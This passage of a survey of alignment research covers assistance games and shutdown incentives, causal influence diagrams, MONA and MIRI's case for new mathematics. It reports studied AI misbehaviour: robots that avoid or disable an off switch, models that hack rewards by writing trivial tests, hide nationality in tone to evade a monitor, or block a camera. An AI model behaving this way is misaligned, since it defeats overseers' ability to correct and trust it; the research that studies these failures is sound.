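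All these theorems assume that the robot's model of the human's reward is correct apart from the unknown $\theta$. Carey (2017) dropped this assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, research that MIRI supported. In his game, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. The programmers have written this reward function correctly in 90% of cases. In the other 10% they have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

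The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever it learns about $\theta$. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 over all games. No outcome gives her more than 2, so she expects to lose however well she plays. An off switch doesn't change this, because an order to shut down is only evidence about $\theta$, and no value of $\theta$ makes shutting down the best choice for this robot.

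Carey then tried some repairs. If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 to her on average. But if the faulty version of the robot can avoid the situation in which she can give that order, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes even the sound version shut down, so the human gets nothing. Utility indifference, one of the ideas in MIRI's 2014 agenda, makes the robot's reward for shutting down equal to what it would have received by carrying on. In the simple version Carey examined, this works if avoiding the switch lowers the robot's reward. It fails if avoiding the switch brings the robot a small gain, for example because it can use the switch's parts for another purpose.

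One reply is that a robot could test its model before relying on it, as Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed. The robot would obey every order for a fixed period while checking whether its model predicts the orders. If the model fails, the robot defers from then on. Carey responded with the example of a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. It sees every order as an order for the same action, so its model predicts them all and passes the test. The robot then always performs the worse of the two actions.

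Assistance games can express the failure Carey describes. He had to add only a probability distribution over the reward functions that the robot's programmers might have given it. Any machine that competently pursues the wrong objective would also have a reason to resist shutdown, whatever mathematics its designers used, so the formalism is to blame only for a narrower problem. The guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the robot's hypotheses, and a Bayesian robot cannot doubt that assumption. A designer can add "my reward function has the wrong sign" as a hypothesis, but nobody can list every possible bug, and Carey considers exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values intractable. He wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that the rest of the machine had no incentive to remove, and he thought it quite feasible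 to describe such a system within CIRL.

### A robot that has finished learning

MIRI raised another objection, the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it learns something from the human's decision. The more it already knows, the less it learns from her decision, so a robot that has learned all it can will override anyone who ever makes mistakes. In the example above, the robot would defer only if the human's error rate was below 0.4 when it was 60% sure, below 0.05 when it was 95% sure, and below 0.001 when it was 99.9% sure.

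Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch even before it has learned more, then gather that information and decide. If the robot in the first example could discover the action's true value this way without any loss, it would expect a value of 6. Deferring is worth $6 - 10p$, so it would disable the switch however rarely the human erred.

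*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley, gives a comic example. Engineers build a machine to satisfy human preferences, and it plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because it is unsure which colour that is, it has good reason to ask about the colour but none to ask about the paperclips themselves.

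Defenders reply that a machine which has really learned what people value would do at least as well without correction, and that making it keep deferring would force it to ignore what it knows. In the example, it overrides the person only when she is more likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also replied that even a robot that knows a person's preferences exactly may lack some fact about the world that she has, and could then choose something she knows to be disastrous. The robot therefore has a reason to listen as long as she knows something useful that it doesn't.

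The first reply is sound if the robot's hypotheses include the person's true preferences. If they don't, as with the paperclips, the robot becomes confident in a false hypothesis and stops deferring anyway. The problems raised by both objections therefore become dangerous for the same reason, a bad list of hypotheses. With a good list, the robot stops deferring because the designers asked for a machine that maximizes the human's reward. If they want one that obeys even when it knows better, they need a different objective, and they will have to choose it themselves whatever mathematics they use. Critics of adaptation have a stronger case when they say that no Bayesian formalism specifies how to handle hypotheses the designers failed to include.

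### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The reply about missing facts raises a question the original game cannot answer, because the human in it knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues removed that assumption. In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unrun is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

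| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. The average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$ if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. No other pair of policies does as well, so an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly, and knows she is rational, will still sometimes act without asking her.

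The same researchers proved that the machine can always defer without loss if the human has all the information the machine has, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the information the human has. The second result is worrying because people care most about shutdown when machines compute faster and have more sensors than they do.

Between the extremes, changes that seem likely to increase the person's oversight can reduce it. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both types of code when the person can see only the first digit of her version number, but about only one type when she can see the whole number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 while her oversight shrinks. Letting the assistant send one extra message before it acts can also change it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

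In each of these cases the machine does what is best for the human as the payoffs define it. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. For example, a person might value being asked for its own sake, and the payoffs in the table above don't include that. Adapting the formalism was still productive. The researchers added private observations to a known game, borrowed a theorem from economics about the value of information, and found a reason for avoiding shutdown that the 2016 model could not represent.

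### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in *AssistanceZero*. An assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both earn +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

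The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best tuned version built about 7% of the house. The researchers then extended AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. Their version, AssistanceZero, trains one network to predict both the hidden blueprint and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to search ahead. Working with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training, it built 27% of the structure and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

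Training an assistant this way requires a simulated person. Simulated people who pursued the reward almost optimally built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Assistants trained with them did worst, so the near-optimal human that inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from was a poor basis for helping real people. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

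The researchers then recruited 16 people, who each built one house repeatedly, first for practice and then alone and with three assistants in random order. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 and an expert human assistant's at 4.0. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, which is how companies begin training chatbots to be helpful, scored 1.7. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

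This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful machines, though it comes from a small study of a single task. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by the full method behind most chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce whatever people rate highly. The reason they give is that people would struggle to rate single moves, such as a step to the left. Their experiment also has no off switch, so it tests helpfulness but not the shutdown results.

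They do claim a safety advantage over RLHF. An assistant in their game earns reward for meeting the person's real goal, so it gains nothing by fooling her into a high rating. This claim is too strong for games in which the person sees only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues cite 2024 work by Scott Emmons and others, which found that assistants in such games can have an incentive to tamper with what the person observes. The Minecraft builder can see the whole house, so this incentive was unlikely to arise.

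For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating each message as a move in an assistance game. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant completed the user's task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who interact over $T$ rounds, where the assistant sees only the person's actions. Their polynomial-time algorithms guarantee the pair at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the total reward that the best joint policies chosen in hindsight would earn, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The researchers also proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally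 intractable.

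## Causal influence diagrams: Pearl's graphs extended to agents

Causal influence diagrams show what a machine would have reason to influence in pursuing an objective somebody has already chosen, whereas an assistance game gives the machine an objective that its designers think is safe.

### Adding decisions to a causal graph

In one of Pearl's graphs every variable follows a fixed rule, so no node stands for a choice that someone makes for a purpose. Decision analysts already drew choices in influence diagrams, which Howard and Matheson described in 1984. These diagrams have separate nodes for decisions and utilities, but their arrows need not be causal, and analysts used them to help people make better decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gave the arrows Pearl's causal meaning. Everitt, Carey and colleagues built on this in *Agent Incentives*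 (2021), using the diagrams to predict what machine learning systems will do.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are what the agent tries to maximize, and structure nodes are everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses, and no arrows leave a utility node. To make the diagram a full model, a researcher gives each structure and utility node a function that computes its value from its parents and some random noise. A decision node has no function until the agent picks a policy. The model is then an ordinary causal model, and Pearl's rules for interventions apply to it.

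The main concept is the instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent follows its best policy, and everything happens as usual except that a variable $X$ takes the value that some other decision $d$ would have given it. If this changes the agent's expected utility, then controlling $X$ matters to the agent. In symbols, an agent that observes $pa^D$ has the incentive if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ gives

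$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D].$$

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision $D$ allows this incentive exactly when a directed path, meaning a route that follows the arrows, runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. If there is no such path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. A path shows only that some choice of numbers would create it, and the real system may have different numbers, so a diagram can rule an incentive out but cannot prove that a particular system has one.

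They gave a similar criterion for response incentives, which concern the variables that every optimal policy reacts to. For example, a university might use applicants' high schools to predict their grades. If race affects which school people attend, an accurate predictor will react to race even though race is not one of its inputs. The university can remove the incentive by withholding the name of the school. With a shutdown button, by contrast, the designer wants the machine to have an incentive to respond.

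### A recommender that changes opinions

One of the main examples is a system that recommends a series of posts and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect the reader's opinions, and the opinions affect what he clicks on. The path from posts through opinions to clicks means the system may have an incentive to change his opinions.

Some invented click rates show how this could happen. Suppose the reader starts out moderate, calm posts leave him moderate, and angry posts make him angry.

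| Reader's opinions | Clicks on calm posts | Clicks on angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 20% |
| Angry | 10% | 60% |

Calm posts get a click rate of 30% and angry posts get 60%, so the system chooses angry posts. The test for an incentive to change the reader's opinions keeps the angry posts but gives the reader the opinions that calm posts would have left him with. The click rate falls from 60% to 20%, so the system gains clicks by changing his opinions.

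Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring the system on predicted clicks instead. A separate model of the reader's original opinions estimates how often he would click, and the system tries to maximize that estimate. In the example, calm posts now score 30% and angry posts 20%, so the system chooses calm ones. The posts still influence the reader's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the score, so the path is broken. The system might still change his mind by accident, but that wouldn't raise its score.

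The 2019 version of the theory would have found too many incentives here, because it counted any variable that would be useful to manipulate, including the opinions the reader held before he saw any posts. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) pointed out that the agent cannot feasibly make some of these changes, so the 2019 definition overstated what shapes its behaviour. The later criterion counts only variables that the agent's decision can affect.

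The redesign's safety also depends on a condition that the diagram does not show, so the same diagram fits both safe and unsafe versions. Everitt and colleagues required the model to predict what the original reader would click, excluding the effect of earlier posts on him. They suggested training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered individually. In practice, engineers usually fit such models to past clicks. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that if posts then began to influence readers differently, the click data would change, which would change the model and, in turn, the system trained on its predictions. The system would be adapting to how its posts influence people, which the redesign was meant to prevent.

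Everitt and his co-authors published this criticism of his own example and wrote that it "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They proposed giving each ordinary variable a mechanism node, which represents the rule connecting that variable to its parents. Researchers can trust the original analysis only if no arrows run into the mechanism nodes of variables other than decisions. When a model is fitted to past clicks, an arrow runs from the way readers react to posts into the mechanism node for predicted clicks, which reveals the problem.

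### Finding the agents in a system

Kenton and colleagues also used the second layer to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will go left, and this change of policy shows that the mouse is an agent.

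A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. The mouse normally also adapts when the ice becomes more or less slippery. It stops adapting once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so its position mattered only as a way of reaching the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turned these tests into an algorithm and proved that it recovers the correct diagram, including which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. The proof relies on strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally after every intervention and break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way, and the agents must be aware of her interventions.

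Kenton and colleagues don't usually count a trained network as an agent, because its policy is frozen once training stops and generally cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do. They do count the whole process that trained it, since training in a different world would have produced a different policy. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it leaves a gap for safety, because someone who has downloaded a finished network can't use the theorem to learn what that network will pursue.

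### What a capable agent must have learned

People can draw a good diagram only if they know how the system's environment works, and they often don't. Two later theorems suggest that a sufficiently capable system must have learned how its environment works.

The first, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns agents that keep choosing well when somebody interferes with their surroundings. For example, an agent might earn 1 for a correct decision about taking an umbrella and 0 for a wrong one, so it takes the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. An experimenter tells it that she will make it rain with probability $m$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when $m$ reaches 0.375, the natural probability of rain $r$ must satisfy $0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5$, so $r = 0.2$. The experimenter has learned the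 natural chance of rain just by watching when the agent's decision changes.

Causal arrows can be recovered from an agent's choices in a similar way. If someone pushes a barometer needle down, only an agent that knows the needle doesn't cause storms will reliably ignore it. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all decision problems of the type they study, the optimal policies under all such interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's losses, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

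This is a demanding condition. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable and with every random mixture of those interventions, though it may be told which intervention has taken place. Its decision must also not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. A program that classifies X-rays meets this requirement, but a robot that moves furniture does not. The researchers expect that the proof can be extended to such robots.

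Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a second theorem for agents that do change their surroundings. Their environment is a Markov decision process without a reward, with finitely many states that the agent can see completely. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ of each transition between states, with an error of at most

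$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.03 if it can handle 501. The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For example, the agent could be asked to try an action 100 times and make it succeed either at most 60 times or more than 60 times. A competent agent pursues the more likely outcome, so moving the threshold until its choice changes shows how often the action succeeds.

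Richens and colleagues derive a model of the world from an agent's policy and goals. This completes a pattern in which planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model. The researchers also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can act optimally with a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities.

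They tested a simplified version of the procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Even so, the recovered model had a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

Both theorems show that a network must contain a good model of the world if it is competent enough, but someone still has to establish that a particular trained network is that competent in a real environment. A network that handles some changes well and others badly might have learned only part of the causal structure. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model but doesn't prove that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof also requires the agent to see the whole state of the world, which a chatbot or a household robot never does. *General Agents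 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove that restriction.

The second theorem also requires less causal knowledge than the first. An agent could predict perfectly how two variables will change together without knowing which of them affects the other. It could achieve any goal in its familiar environment and still fail when somebody interfered with one of the variables. To predict an agent's behavior after such interference, a designer would need the stronger assumptions of the 2024 theorem.

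### MONA: from a diagram to an experiment

This theory connects most clearly to language model training through work on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent does something harmless-looking now because it will make cheating possible later. People who inspect each action separately could easily miss this. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) changed the training so that the agent would gain nothing from setting up such a plan.

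In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. At each step $i$ the agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

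Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

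In the second environment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

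The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw the block fall in. The agent could collect the reward twice by parking one block in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent did not learn this trick, but agents that took more future steps into account did.

The causal analysis made a modest contribution to this work. Farquhar had already written a paper with Carey and Everitt about objectives that ignore some causal paths, which is on the Causal Incentives Working Group's publication list. Farquhar and colleagues treat the redesigned recommender as a special case of MONA. They used a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent does. But they call the proof straightforward, and most of the result is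 visible in the formula, which contains no future rewards. Training on approval goes back to a 2014 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

The diagram is more useful for showing what the approval must not depend on. In one variation of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and used the result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to pass the nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary. A diagram of this variation would have an arrow from the outcome to the approval, which would create a path from the summary through the later decision to the reward. The theorem also shows that under MONA the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

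Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover every way a model might cheat. A MONA model can still learn a hack that takes a single step, such as code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It might also pursue a longer hack for reasons unrelated to this training, since the theorem only describes what the training rewards. MONA can also discourage good actions that the overseer misjudges. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder, and an overseer who shared their view would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in early 2025 to monitor existing systems more closely before resorting to MONA, which they intended for much more capable ones.

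### Who draws the diagram

Every conclusion from a causal influence diagram depends on the causal relationships that someone chose to draw. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these relationships must be known in advance, but argue that designers often do know them, because they follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This argument is good for MONA, where the researchers decided which rewards would count towards which action, but weaker for the recommender, because no designer decides how angry posts affect a reader.

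Richens and Everitt draw another reply from the world-model theorems. They note that some researchers doubt whether safety methods based on causal models are practical, because such models are hard to learn, but argue that people could extract a model from any agent that is robust enough. So far they and their colleagues have done this only in small simulated environments. The model would also come too late for a designer who wants to check an objective before training a powerful agent on it.

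Even someone who understands a system well can leave something important out of its diagram. In 2019, Christiano gave the example of actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions based on those predictions. Together they learn to influence the world to earn reward. Since the actor only follows the critic, it seems reasonable to draw only the critic as an agent. But the critic is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, and this diagram has no path from those predictions through the outside world to the score. The analysis therefore implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

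Kenton and colleagues reply that their experiments would have caught the mistake, because the actor also adapts and therefore counts as a second agent. A simpler diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent also gives the right answer. However, the path criterion applies only to diagrams with one agent, so they concede that the two-agent diagram would need a new definition of incentives.

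This also answers part of the complaint that the formalism assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment. In the 2021 theory, the person drawing the diagram labels one node as the decision. With the later algorithm, an experimenter can discover which nodes are decisions, provided she already has a list of variables and can alter the rule behind each one. Kenton and colleagues expect this to be most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. The algorithm does not explain how an embedded agent could reason about a world that includes its own reasoning.

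## The case for new mathematics

Researchers who want new mathematics for alignment think the field is confused about its basic concepts. If nobody can say exactly what a goal is, or what it means for a machine to pursue one, theorems in an existing formalism may be correct but fail to address the problem.

### Deconfusion

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda, made this argument in an update that MIRI published in 2018. He described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", which lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, he recalled being puzzled at ten about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. In his view, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think clearly about infinity because he had learned the better concepts that Georg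 Cantor and others had since worked out.

Soares suspected that the concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were still too muddled to use safely. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want ice cream and use birth control. Engineers who train a network to do one thing may likewise get a network that pursues something else. To prevent this, they would need to understand what it means for a network to have a target of its own, which Soares admitted still confused him. Yet they could build a highly capable machine without this understanding, since evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything.

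His other example was AlphaGo, which reasons only about a Go board. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't require accurate physics, because ancient people reasoned about the world well without it. If it requires the system to contain a small representation of all of reality, someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. Soares concluded that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that nobody could yet do this for alignment.

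Even if Soares was right about the confusion, resolving it may not require new mathematics. In a footnote, he listed past examples of deconfusion that led to flourishing fields, including the reworking of Newton's laws into Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics and Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis. In both cases, mathematicians mostly reorganized or tightened existing mathematics. MIRI's researchers need a more specific argument to show that existing formalisms are inadequate for alignment, and they find it in embedded agency.

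Standard models such as AIXI place the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent embedded in its environment has no function from actions to results that it could optimize from outside, and that its model of the world must leave out detail to fit inside the world. The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical object whose parts can be modified and work against one another.

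MIRI called its research on such problems highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained that the researchers, who had not set out to solve philosophical puzzles, ran into trouble with self-reference and counterfactuals as soon as they tried to sketch how to align a powerful AI system.

### The rocket analogy

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the same view in a fictional dialogue, also published by MIRI, set in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newton's physics. Alfonso assumes that a pilot could point a spaceplane at the Moon and adjust the course in flight. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", replies that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky, and that the chance of success is currently about zero.

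Beth's institute is studying how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will launch a spaceplane from a cannon. Beth answers that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. In our world, Newton solved it. A falling ball drops about 5 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by about 5 metres over 8 kilometres. A ball moving sideways at 8 kilometres per second therefore keeps falling without getting closer to the ground. This explains why the Moon stays in orbit, though it doesn't help anyone design an engine.

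Beth chose cannons because people had been calculating the paths of cannonballs since the sixteenth century. She can use that mathematics to show exactly how a ball hits the ground, but she can't prove anything about a rocket with realistic acceleration and air resistance. Her colleagues develop new mathematics when the existing mathematics isn't enough. They often need to turn accelerations into positions, so they are inventing integral calculus by studying what happens when they add up more and more vectors that get smaller and smaller. The theorists in Yudkowsky's defence of new mathematics thus reuse what they can and invent only where they are stuck.

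The dialogue shows what it would be like to lack a crucial idea, but gives no evidence that alignment researchers are in that position. They might lack much more. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* imagines people planning a Moon landing in 1400, when they also lacked the physics, chemistry, materials and precision engineering, and would first have had to invent systematic science. Researchers might also lack less than Yudkowsky thinks. Alfonso could be right if engineers can launch, miss and correct their aim many times. Beth's approach makes most sense if a few basic ideas are missing and failed launches would do too much damage for engineers to learn from them.

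### Definitions that survive optimization

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth tried to make the case without a metaphor. He began with a simple plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and engineers train a machine to produce the good ones. But people will sometimes label bad outcomes as good, and the machine may learn a goal that matches the labels only in training. Both faults look minor until the machine optimizes hard. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good proxy once people start optimizing for it. Wentworth retold a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when it was rewarded for the number it produced, then heavy lumps when planners rewarded weight instead.

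Wentworth argued that some measures don't break down in this way. Suppose a designer wants to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. She could make the correlation between the signals and the leak zero, but an eavesdropper might still learn something. For example, let the internal signal $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak be $Y = X^2$. The correlation is zero, but anyone who receives $Y = 0$ knows that $X = 0$. The designer should instead have measured the mutual information,

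$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is about 0.92 bits here. If it were zero, $X$ and $Y$ would be independent, and the eavesdropper could learn nothing about $X$ from $Y$, however clever she was.

Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name". He wants one for human values, or at least for something that reliably points to them. With True Names for "optimizer" and "goal", researchers could inspect a trained network for goals its makers did not intend. He expects the search to lead to more basic concepts, such as abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness.

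A commenter objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law concerns generalization rather than approximation. Suppose a proxy never differs from the true value by more than $\varepsilon$. The option it rates highest may be overrated by up to $\varepsilon$, and the true best option may be underrated by up to $\varepsilon$, so the chosen option is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best. Proxies are dangerous when they are accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in new ones. A True Name can therefore be slightly inaccurate as long as the error stays small everywhere.

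Wentworth also conceded that people sometimes succeed without exact definitions. Competition and reputation gave people decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. One-time pads, an unbreakable kind of code, seemed secure before anyone proved that they were. But people repeatedly ruined markets and codes because they didn't know which features mattered. With powerful AI, they might not notice such a mistake until it was too late.

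This is a strong argument for robust definitions, but it doesn't show that they require new mathematics. Mutual information uses ordinary probabilities and comes from Shannon's theory. The causal test for whether an agent has an incentive to control a variable is also an attempt at an exact definition, and it uses Pearl's models. Wentworth admitted that his post "mostly fails" because it gives the abstract reasons for foundational research without conveying the experience that leads researchers to it.

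In a 2025 online discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, made the stronger claim that researchers need to complete the theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches to alignment are promising. By "complete" she meant bringing it to the state of computational complexity theory, where researchers know exactly what complexity is and can determine it for many problems, though famous conjectures remain unproven. She later said "create" would have been a better word. Another researcher doubted that anyone could finish such a theory soon but agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous one.

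Kosoy's plan takes time. *A note about differential technological development* points out that many people can study current AI systems in parallel, while work that depends on a new conceptual framework has to be done in sequence. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers must first grow up with a half-finished version of the framework. Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. But if superintelligence arrives within two to three years, as Irving expects, researchers will have to choose between approaches without her theory, unless machines help them build it much faster.

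### A field without a paradigm

Outsiders who see little progress may conclude that the researchers are on the wrong track. In 2016 Anna Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board and had worked there until 2012, offered another explanation, based on the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. She described four stages in the life of an idea:

1. A single researcher has a glimmer of something she cannot put into words.
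2. She can half explain it to a few colleagues who think much as she does.
3. Many people in the field read about it and find it somewhat interesting, but disagree about its value.
4. She or others can state it clearly, and everyone in the field recognizes its value.

Many ideas turn out to be illusory at each stage. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argued that a field begins without a paradigm, a shared view of its problems and methods. Salamon took this to mean that no work in a field without a paradigm gets past the third stage, and she thought this was true of AI safety. Moving an idea to the next stage is itself research, and she thought it could take years even for a good idea.

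She concluded that researchers in such a field should have secure funding that doesn't tie them to one institution, and should be free to work on whatever seems most promising to them. In her view, different approaches should compete for researchers, and funders should not choose between them, since funders usually know less about the details. She also wanted people trained in different fields, such as physics, mathematics and AI, so that they wouldn't all share the same prejudices. She accepted that secure funding might make the typical researcher less productive, because she thought most of the value would come from a few exceptional successes.

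Another contributor to the discussion worried that this would excuse poor explanations. Salamon agreed that researchers should work hard to explain what they are doing, but she was more doubtful about choosing projects because they would be easy to explain. UK AISI later took nearly the opposite approach when it screened applications to the Alignment Project for relevance.

Salamon's account plausibly describes young fields, but it gives no way to tell a good research programme from a bad one. An idea that stays at the third stage for ten years may need more time or may have nothing in it, and funders who distrust all outside judgement cannot tell which. Her proposal is best suited to supporting many small programmes, so that a funder can afford for most of them to fail.

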